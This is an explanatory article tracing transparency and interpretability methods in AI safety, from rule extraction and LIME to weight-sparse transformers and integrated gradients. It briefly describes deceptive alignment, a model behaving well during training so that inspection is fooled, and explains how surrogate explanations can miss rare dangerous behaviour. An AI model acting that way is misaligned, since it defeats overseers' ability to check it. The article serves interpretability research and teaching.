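# Transparency techniques in AI safety: the methods the term covered before mechanistic interpretability

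## What AI safety researchers meant by transparency

In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, "transparency" long meant the degree to which people can understand a system by looking inside it. The opposite is a black box, a system that people know only through its inputs and outputs. Until about 2020, researchers also used the word for techniques meant to provide this understanding, such as rewriting a neural network as a list of rules or producing pictures of what its parts respond to. Most of this work is now called interpretability. Its best-known branch is mechanistic interpretability, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes as aiming to understand the computational mechanisms behind what networks can do.

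### What a network contains

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants a computer has adjusted until the answers come out right. A very small one can control a hallway light with a switch at each end, where the light should be on when exactly one switch is up. Call the switches a and b, and write 1 for up and 0 for down. A network is made of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and adds a constant called its bias. Many neurons then replace a negative total with zero. The hallway network needs two neurons of that kind, p = max(0, a + b) and q = max(0, a + b − 1), and an output neuron that computes p − 2q, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. With both switches down, p, q and the output are all 0. With one up, p is 1, q is 0 and the output is 1. With both up, p is 2, q is 1 and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

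The values that p, q and the output neuron take for a given input are called their activations. Neurons p and q make up one layer, and the output neuron makes up another. A "deep" network has many layers, each taking the activations of the previous layer as its input.

In practice, the weights are learned from examples rather than entered by hand. Training starts with random values and corrects them. Suppose it has got every weight right except the −2, which is still −1. With both switches up, the output is then 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, and the squared error is 1. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. For this weight it is 2 (twice the difference between the output and its target, times the activation of q), so raising the weight increases the error and lowering it reduces the error. Lowering the weight by one tenth of the gradient changes it to −1.2,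 the output to 0.8 and the squared error to 0.64. Training a large network repeats this for all the weights at once, over a great many examples.

The finished hallway network consists of nine numbers (six weights and three biases): 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2, 0. To understand how it works, somebody has to notice that p counts the raised switches, that q detects when both are up, and that the output cancels the count in that case. A different network passes the same four tests: p = max(0, a − b), q = max(0, b − a), with p + q as the output. Here p detects when only switch a is up, and q detects when only switch b is up. If both switches jam halfway, at 0.5, the first network gives 1 and the second gives 0. Tests with the switches fully up or down can't reveal this difference, but a person who understands both networks can predict it without running either. Much of what safety researchers hoped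 to gain from transparency was this ability to predict behaviour in situations that the tests had left out.

Networks in use have millions or even billions of such numbers, according to *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, and an automated procedure found them. Developers can print out every number and still be unable to explain a network's answer.

### Choosing a transparent kind of AI

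Early safety writing treated transparency mostly as a property of the kind of algorithm an engineer chose. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) imagined a bank that uses an algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. The bank hides applicants' race from the algorithm, yet approvals for black applicants keep falling. In a trial with ten equally qualified people, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network or the product of a genetic algorithm, which breeds candidate programs by mutation and selection. But if the bank used a decision tree (a flow chart of questions about the applicant) or a Bayesian network (a diagram of quantities and the probabilities that link them), an auditor may discover that the algorithm relies on the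 addresses of people who were born or once lived in poor districts.

That kind of transparency helps trace a bad decision to its cause. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had a different kind in mind for a machine with general intelligence. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could foresee that its moves would tend towards winning, but not what the moves would be. Similarly, inspecting the design of a general intelligence might verify that it was searching for solutions people would call ethical, without revealing which solution it would find. The inspector would be checking the system's goal, which is much harder than finding a postcode in a decision tree.

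Two years later, in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, summarised what he took to be a common view among engineers. He wrote that black-box testing gives some confidence in a system and transparency makes further checks possible, but that many of the most capable methods are among the least transparent. He then placed three families of AI methods along a spectrum from black box to transparent.

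Logical methods ranked as the most transparent. Programmers write the system's knowledge by hand as statements with exact meanings, so others can examine it, and sometimes they can prove mathematically that the system meets its specification. Evolutionary algorithms tend to produce long programs with irrelevant pieces attached to the working core. Machine learning methods varied widely, from decision trees, which were fairly readable, to neural networks, which were close to black boxes. Muehlhauser quoted an engineer's remark from 1999 that inspecting a network's weights "yields little explicit information" about why it gives a particular result. He added in a footnote that a working computer copy of a human brain, if someone could build it today, would still be mostly a black box, even with every bit of it in searchable memory.

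Muehlhauser acknowledged that transparent methods have limits. A proof of correctness covers only the conditions that the person writing the specification thought of. Even in IBM's CICS, a much-cited success for such proofs, engineers had applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system. He advised investing disproportionately in transparent methods, and also in techniques for making opaque methods less opaque. He knew of a few such techniques, including extracting readable rules from a trained network, where he called the work still fairly primitive, and searching for the input that most strongly activates a given neuron.

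He closed with three open questions, and they have aged better than the spectrum:

- How does transparency change with scale? A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to follow than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but it is unclear that this holds at 100,000 of each.
- Do the categories track transparency at all? Engineers can express the same probabilistic model of the world in logic or as a Bayesian network.
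- How much of a system's transparency belongs to the system, and how much to the user interface through which people inspect it?

Readers on the forum LessWrong pressed on the same weak spots. In the discussion thread, also titled *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, one commenter suspected that transparency had become a goal pursued for its own sake, since it would not help with sufficiently complex systems however clearly people designed them. Another proposed that a system is transparent exactly when people can write valid proofs about its behaviour. A third thought that source code actively misleads reviewers, because a variable's name tells them what a piece of code is supposed to do and they stop checking what it does. The best reply to this came from someone who offered the example of quicksort, a standard method of sorting lists. Time it on a thousand random lists and it looks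 fast; an attacker who has studied how it works can construct the rare list on which it becomes very slow. (The sceptic answered that serious black-box testing would not stick to random lists, which is fair, but one has to know what to look for.)

### Inspecting an opaque one

The advice to prefer transparent methods assumed that developers would have a choice. As deep learning spread, that choice seemed increasingly unrealistic, because nearly all the systems that worked best were neural networks. The term "transparency" was still used loosely when the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* in 2015, and one grantee described research on "increasing the transparency of AI robotic systems". But by 2016 the works that safety researchers cited under transparency were about visualising neural networks. Researchers wanted to see inside the opaque systems that people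 were going to build anyway, and nobody was proposing to replace those systems with decision trees.

In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020), Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher at Berkeley, expected powerful future systems to consist of something like neural networks with very many parameters. He thought such models might not be transparent by default, and that designing a very transparent and capable model by hand might be hard. He drew this from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Filan therefore wanted developers to inspect networks and, if possible, to push them towards readability during training with little loss of performance.

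A commenter on the post doubted that this could work at scale. People design laptops to be understandable, and humanity as a whole does understand them, yet the commenter, with plenty of training in computer science, could not explain mechanistically how one works. A network, the commenter argued, has none of those advantages. Filan answered that only the developers would need to understand the network, and that hardly anyone had tried to. This exchange returned to Muehlhauser's question about scale, except that both sides now assumed the system would be an opaque network. Researchers had also taken up his question about interfaces. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined techniques usually studied separately into interfaces for exploring a network.

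### Inspection, training and architecture

In his 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of research he did at OpenAI, Evan Hubinger asked how an overseer could become confident that a model will never behave unacceptably, even on inputs that nobody can produce in advance. Most of the conditions for that confidence depended on seeing into the model, which he discussed under the heading "The core problem: transparency". He distinguished three ways to achieve transparency. Transparency via inspection applies tools to the trained model. Transparency via training gives the model an incentive to be as transparent as possible during training. Transparency via architecture designs the model to be easier for people to understand from the start.

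Hubinger expected to need some combination of methods. In one of his sketches, the architecture has separate compartments for the model's picture of the world and its objective. Inspection verifies that each is in its own compartment and nowhere else, and training rewards the model for passing.

Mark Xu's *Transparency Trichotomy* (2021) examines the routes by three criteria. Scalability is how easily a method extends to more parameters, data and computing power. Gameability is how much optimising against a tool reduces its value. Quality is the level and type of understanding the tool provides.

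Inspection scaled badly at the time because it relied on human labour. For example, researchers had gone through the 64 detectors in the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and judged 28 of them to be Gabor filters, which respond to stripes or edges at a particular angle. Xu thought that automation might eventually take over most of this work. He thought inspection was about as easy to game as human judgement, and that the most likely source of trouble was deceptive alignment, a hypothesised case in which a model understands the training process and deliberately behaves well during it. He did not estimate how good inspection would be, because that would depend on how hard people looked.

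Training for transparency has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A penalty for being hard to understand can apply to a network of any size, as long as calculating it takes little compute. But the penalty has to be a formula with a gradient, which probably means a simple one, and a simple formula will capture only a weak kind of understanding. The penalty is also subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop measuring well once somebody optimises for it. The available example was tree regularisation, which pushes a network during training towards behaviour that a small decision tree can imitate. Xu accepted another researcher's argument that this does not make the network more interpretable.

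Xu was most pessimistic about transparent architectures. None could compete with black-box networks in 2021, and a readable design can become unreadable as it grows. People can easily follow a decision tree over five variables but would struggle with one over five million. MuZero, a game-playing system that combines a partly readable search with neural networks, looked like an improvement, but its training does not guarantee that the component named "value net" only estimates the value of positions. The same complaint had long been made about variable names in source code. Xu also recalled an experiment in which an evolutionary process designed an electronic circuit. One logic gate was not connected to the rest, but the circuit needed it because the design relied on a physical interaction that the circuit diagram does not show.

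A reader commenting on *Transparency Trichotomy* argued that sorting methods into classes and scoring them was beside the point, because "we do not understand what “understanding a model” means", at least not well enough to optimise for it with any confidence. People inspecting a model can recognise a filter in an early layer, but they would probably miss a search algorithm implemented by many such filters together. People training a model to be transparent don't know which metric to reward, and those designing one don't know which architectural properties matter. Xu agreed that these were roughly one problem and that he had made about zero progress on it, but he still thought the framing useful because the route one plans to take affects what kind of understanding one should look for.

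The commenter seems to have the stronger argument. Predicting the halfway case is a fair test of whether a person understands the hallway light. But nobody could list the cases that matter for a large network, so nobody could tell whether a tool had provided enough understanding.

Around 2018 researchers mostly used the word "transparency" without defining it, and applied it to whatever helped them look into a network. Paul Christiano gave two examples of transparency work that year. One was feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly excite a chosen neuron. The other was an older study that did the same for whole categories of object and also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output. People also used the word for probes, small classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. The post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*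 applies it more broadly, to simple algorithms that people can follow but that are less powerful, to small readable models that approximate large ones, and to Filan's 2018 proposal for turning a network into pseudocode that describes how it makes its decisions. Filan's proposal was by far the most ambitious of these. Two years later a commenter thought that Chris Olah and his collaborators, after several years of work on a single image classifier, were "maybe getting close" to that kind of understanding of it.

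## Readable stand-ins and networks built to be readable

Filan's idea of turning a network into something like a program had a long history. In the 1990s, researchers built many systems for extracting readable rules from trained networks. In a 1995 survey, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle sorted these systems mainly by how much of the network they used. Decompositional methods find rules for individual neurons and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its answers alone. (The survey called mixtures of the two eclectic.)

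The two networks for the hallway light illustrate the difference. A decompositional method would first write a rule for what each neuron detects, then a rule for how the neurons control the light. In the first network, the light is on when p is active and q isn't. In the second, it is on when either neuron is active. A pedagogical method would try all four switch settings and produce the same rules for both networks, because they give the same answers. The pedagogical method doesn't show how a network reaches its answers, but it works on any system that gives answers.

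### Growing a tree from a network's answers

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik described a pedagogical method called TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They had earlier found that a common type of decompositional method, which treats each neuron as roughly on or off, typically produced far too many rules for people to follow. TREPAN instead produces a small decision tree in four steps.

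1. It runs the training examples through the network and replaces their true labels with the network's answers. From then on the tree is learning to imitate the network, mistakes included.
2. It chooses which branch of the tree to extend next. Each branch gets a score, reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at that branch and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. A branch with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A branch with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so it comes first.
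3. It chooses a question that splits the inputs at that branch. An ordinary tree learner has fewer and fewer examples to go on as it moves down the tree. TREPAN can invent new inputs that satisfy every condition on the way to the branch and get the network's answers to them, so it always considers at least 1,000. The question can take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?", which packs several simple rules into one.
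4. It stops extending a branch once there is less than a 5% chance that the network's commonest answer there covers under 95% of inputs. It stops altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik tried this on four tasks, using networks with at most one layer of 40 neurons between input and output. In their results, accuracy is the share of test cases answered correctly, and fidelity is the share on which the tree and the network agree. C4.5 is a standard program that learns a decision tree directly from the data.

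| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller, averaging 10 questions for protein-coding DNA compared with 155 for C4.5. Craven and Shavlik used tree size to measure comprehensibility and did not test whether people understood the trees.

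### What fidelity leaves out

The promoter results show that such a tree can be a poor guide to where the network fails. The task is to decide whether a stretch of DNA is a promoter, a place where the copying of a gene begins. There are only two possible answers, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagreed on 14.3% of test cases, and the tree's accuracy was 3 points lower than the network's. The tree must therefore have been wrong where the network was right in 8.65% of cases, and right where the network was wrong in 5.65%. The network was wrong in only 9.4% of cases overall, so the tree gave the right answer in about 60% of the cases the network got wrong, and anyone who studied the tree to find the network's failures would have missed most of them.

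A surrogate (a readable stand-in for a network) can have high fidelity, meaning that it agrees with the network on most inputs, and still miss all of the network's dangerous behavior. Suppose a network does something dangerous on 40 of 10,000 inputs. A surrogate with 95% fidelity disagrees with the network on 500 inputs. Those could include all 40, in which case the surrogate would look perfectly safe. The same could happen at 99% fidelity, where there are 100 disagreements. Only above 99.6% is the surrogate certain to reproduce at least one of the dangerous answers.

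TREPAN's scoring rule makes this outcome more likely. A branch that one input in a thousand reaches can never score more than 0.001, however badly the tree does there, so TREPAN will probably place its 15 questions elsewhere. This suits a summary of a network's usual behavior, but a safety auditor mostly wants to know about the unusual cases.

Muehlhauser's 2013 post for MIRI mentioned a proposal to carry out formal safety analyses on rules extracted from networks. A proof about the rules would hold for the network only where the two agree, and it would not show where they do. Transcoders and replacement models, modern surrogates for parts of a language model, have to be checked for the same mismatch.

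### Explaining one answer at a time

A small tree can't match a large network everywhere, but a simple model may match it well near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used this idea to introduce LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain how a classifier labelled a particular email, LIME makes many copies of the email with random words missing and records the classifier's output for each. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original, then fits a linear model in which each word raises or lowers the output by a fixed amount. The explanation is a short list of words with their amounts. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

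In symbols, the explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, π measures closeness to x, L is the error of g as an imitation of f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues used

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ lists which words or patches each copy still contains. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The penalty Ω is zero for an explanation with up to K words and infinite for a longer one.

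The weighting matters even for the hallway light. When both switches are up, the light is off, and LIME can "delete" a switch by lowering it. The samples are both up (output 0), only a up (1), only b up (1) and neither up (0). If all four count equally, the best linear fit with a constant term is 0.5 regardless of the switches. But the sample with neither switch up is the furthest from the original. With its weight close to zero, the best fit is about 2 − a − b, which is right for the other three samples, and each raised switch now counts against the light being on. When only a is up, lowering it turns the light off, so a counts in favour of the light being on. Each explanation is correct for its own input but doesn't describe the network.

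Ribeiro and colleagues showed that explanations of this kind can expose a bad classifier. One classifier, trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, was 94% accurate on held-out posts but 57.3% accurate on a new collection of web pages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. Crowd workers who were not experts in machine learning then looked at the explanations and chose words to remove. After three rounds by successive workers, which took about 11 minutes in all, the resulting classifier did much better on the new pages.

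In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 suspected that it was using snow. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The effect was large, but the researchers had planted a simple flaw and included two photographs that revealed it.

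They also listed limitations. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain why, since the colour is everywhere. And if the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, no linear model will fit it there. They thought the method was fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among several sources of uncertainty that LIME users should not overlook.

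Another difficulty for safety is that somebody has to choose which inputs to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to pick a small, varied set automatically, but it favours words that help to explain many inputs, so a trigger that matters in one case out of 10,000 would rank near the bottom.

### Training a network to resemble a tree

TREPAN and LIME leave the network unchanged. Mike Wu and colleagues, in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017), changed the training so that a small decision tree could closely imitate the finished network. Their method, tree regularisation, adds a penalty to the usual measure of error. The penalty is the average number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needs to imitate the network. It would be 2 for the hallway light, because the answer always depends on both switches, and 0 for a network that always answers "off".

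Fitting a tree is not a smooth calculation, so this penalty has no gradient for training to follow. As *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* explains, Wu and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the penalty and used the gradient of that estimate instead. They had to retrain the second network as the first changed, which nearly doubled the total training time. They tested the method on medical records, including tasks related to sepsis and HIV treatment. The resulting networks did much better than decision trees trained on the same tasks, and agreed with the trees fitted to them in about 85–90% of test cases. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) later fitted separate trees to separate regions of the input, for problems where a single tree was a poor match.

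One reader of *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* asked what happens if something goes wrong in one of the 10–15% of cases where the network and the tree disagree. The post's author had no good answer. Two other readers wondered why anyone would keep the network. If the tree is accurate enough to explain the network, people could use the tree instead and treat the network as a convenient way to train it.

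Xu's verdict that tree regularisation does not make networks more interpretable came from Alex Flint. In *Search versus design*, Flint holds that people can comprehend an artefact if there is a simple and accurate story about it, and if it consists of parts that they can comprehend in the same way, with only a little glue between them. A car meets this demanding standard, but a living tree does not, even after centuries of botany. By Flint's standard, the penalty measures the wrong thing, because it depends only on the network's predictions. Both hallway networks would receive the same penalty, and so would a network that reached the same answers through a thousand tangled neurons.

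Flint thought that training needs some pressure towards comprehensibility. He argued that most of the networks that could do a given job are messy inside, and that each training step will probably make the network messier unless something prevents it.

### The case for doing without black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against explaining black boxes when the stakes are high. In a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she wrote that developers should instead train models that people can read directly, because a separate explanation may persuade people without being a true account of the model. One of her examples, which *Search versus design* reproduces, predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three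 earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. A defendant's lawyer can read this rule and argue against it.

Rudin argued that in most cases readable models need not be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. A finite set of data can't single out one best model, so many models will usually perform almost as well as the best. If there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be readable. Flint found this persuasive and concluded that the real trade-off is between readability and ease of implementation. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard search problem, while training a neural network is comparatively easy. But researchers have to solve the search problem only once, and then everybody can use the solution.

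His first criticism was that a model might be too complicated to understand just by looking at it but still be easy to understand with a good manual, as a 3D printer is, so developers could build complex models and accurate manuals together. His second was that simplicity is a weak guide to what people find easy. Most people follow complicated social situations without effort but struggle with abstract algebra, which is simple by any formal measure.

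A bigger problem is that Rudin's example starts from facts that already mean something, such as age and earlier offences. A photograph starts as millions of pixel values, and no short list of rules about individual pixels will recognise a bird. *How transparency changed over time* says that experts have to construct hand-designed features for each new domain, and that the "bitter lesson" Filan drew on applies to these features too. Rudin saw promise in networks such as ProtoPNet, which classifies a picture by matching its regions to similar ones in training pictures. People can look at the matched regions and judge whether they make sense, but ordinary opaque layers still determine which regions count as similar.

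The objection that readable models are less accurate still stood for images and language when Xu assessed transparent architectures in 2021. Rudin's argument shows that an accurate, readable model is likely to exist if the set of nearly optimal models is large enough. It does not show that the set is large enough for language, and nobody has produced a readable model that writes as well as an opaque one. Her position seems much harder to dispute for lending, bail and similar decisions based on a table of facts.

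### Transformers with most of their weights removed

The hallway network is readable partly because it has so few weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to bring some of that readability to language models. They worked with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer alternates layers of ordinary neurons with attention layers, whose components (called heads) carry information from earlier words or symbols to later ones.

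After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. This left each neuron connected to very few others. They also limited nonzero activations to about one in four.

The researchers trained the models on Python code. To measure how readable the models were, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as ending a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of connected components that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted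 code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The two neurons and the parts of the attention head involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the circuit's 9.

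Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two. The researchers realised that this method should fail on very long lists, because the extra text dilutes the average. When they tested long lists on the complete model, it did close nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because understanding a circuit let people predict a failure on inputs outside the original test, which was the original attraction of transparency.

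In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. The researchers concluded that nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes the limit on size and the extra computing power as unsolved problems. Even in the small models, each of the three circuits that the researchers explained in full took about a day of work, and they had picked those three because they looked simple.

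In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori raised a different doubt, about whether the circuits work the same way as the complete models. He trained small sparse models on children's stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits were smaller. One task was to choose the last word in sentences like "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged him". In the examples he used to find the circuits, the two people were always of opposite sex, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the sex of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The complete model was also right 81% of the time when both people were of the same sex, so it must usually have matched the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs found a circuit that did the task well, but many of those circuits instead used the opposite of the second name.

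One researcher was able to find a circuit of about 30 components even for a nonsense task, in which the correct last word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit extracted from a model is also a surrogate for it, and has the same fidelity problem as earlier surrogates, since it can give the same answers as the model on the test cases but work differently.

Drori blamed the procedure for finding circuits and said his results had little bearing on sparse training itself. He had also departed from the original procedure by setting removed components to zero instead of to their averages. This gave him smaller circuits, but he later suspected they were less faithful. His objection doesn't apply to the experiment with long lists, because that failure occurred in the complete model. One commenter suggested a tougher test in which an adversary chooses which components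 outside the circuit to switch off so as to do the most damage.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero, collected the places in a body of text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted". A rule passed only if it also held on fresh text. By their strictest count, 15% of the nonzero weights passed in the OpenAI model and 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5% in the dense counterpart of Drori's model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best case roughly six out of seven nonzero weights have no reliable short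 description. A passing rule also describes only when a weight matters, so people would still have to work out what the weight contributes.

Limiting activations instead of weights may take less compute. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer and only 8 of them active at a time. They had a language model describe what each of 100 neurons responded to, then tested whether it could use the descriptions to tell when the neurons would be active. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well, where guessing would score 50%. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense one. For 14 of 15 prompts, the researchers found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that almost reproduced the model's prediction,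 though they did so by setting everything else to zero, as Drori had.

None of these groups has offered a readable replacement for a leading language model. Leo Gao wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train special models is a downside of his approach, which he accepts because the circuits are so clean. He and his colleagues also tried to use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model to match an already trained dense model, along with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second attempt, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

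## Tracing an output back to inputs and training examples

LIME has to run a classifier on many altered copies of an input. Researchers can avoid this with a neural network, because the calculation that supplies gradients for training can be carried one step further back to give the rate at which the output changes with each input. They use such rates to compute attributions, which are scores for how much an input, an internal component or a training example contributed to an output. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while people mostly want to know the effect of a large one, such as removing the snow from a photograph of a wolf.

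### Gradient saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a simple case. If a classifier's score for "dog" were a weighted sum of the pixel values in an image I, the size of each pixel's weight would show how much that pixel mattered. A deep network's score is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to one particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

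S(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at one point. The list w contains one gradient per pixel. A saliency map shades each pixel by the absolute size of its gradient, using the largest of the three channels in a colour image. Drawing the map takes only one backward pass through the network.

Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network on 1.2 million pictures whose labels gave the object but not its position, yet the maps could still be used to locate objects. The researchers treated the top 5% of pixels as probable object and the bottom 30% as probable background, then used a standard colour-segmentation program to classify the rest. In a 2013 contest for locating objects, with five guesses per picture, this method had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning entry had an error rate of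 29.9%, but it was trained on object positions. The group's own entry from the previous year was also trained on positions, and its error rate was 50.0%. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are. They are weaker evidence of what the network relied on, since it might recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf underneath.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

The network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z), has one input and one hidden neuron. Its output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1 because the neuron has saturated, with an activation of 0 for all x ≥ 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient saliency gives x no importance. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common refinement, also gives 0. Yet x is the only input, and the output would have been 0 instead of 1 if x had been 0.

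Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to argue that attribution needs a baseline, meaning an input that stands for the absence of whatever the network detects. For pictures they suggested a black image. Their method, integrated gradients, scores input i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output, x the input, x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In words: travel in a straight line from the baseline to the input, average the gradient along the way, and multiply by the distance covered. In the example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the journey from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and x gets a score of 1, which is the whole of the rise.

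That the score equals the rise is no accident. Integrated gradients have a property called completeness:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, for the same reason that the slopes along a road add up to the total climb. A computer can only approximate the scores, by sampling the gradient at a finite number of points. With five evenly spaced points in the example (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), two of the five gradients are 1, so the average gradient is 0.4 and the score is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct difference, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation system, and they advised developers to check the sum every time.

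The method revealed some faults. A network that sorted questions by the type of answer they required had learned to treat the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which the researchers traced to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds.

Completeness still leaves the user to choose a baseline and a method of dividing the credit. An input that equals its baseline value always scores zero, so with a black baseline, black pixels get no credit, even if the network recognises pandas by their dark patches. The straight-line path from baseline to input is also a choice. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with both baselines at 0. Integrated gradients credit x₁ with the entire output because it is the smaller input all along the line. Shapley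 values, which come from the theory of sharing the gains of cooperation and underlie the popular tool SHAP, instead switch the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and average each input's effect over every possible order. They give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, but claimed that the straight line was the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that counterexamples later refuted the original uniqueness claims. It supplies repaired versions based on other lists of requirements, which support integrated gradients only for users who accept those requirements.

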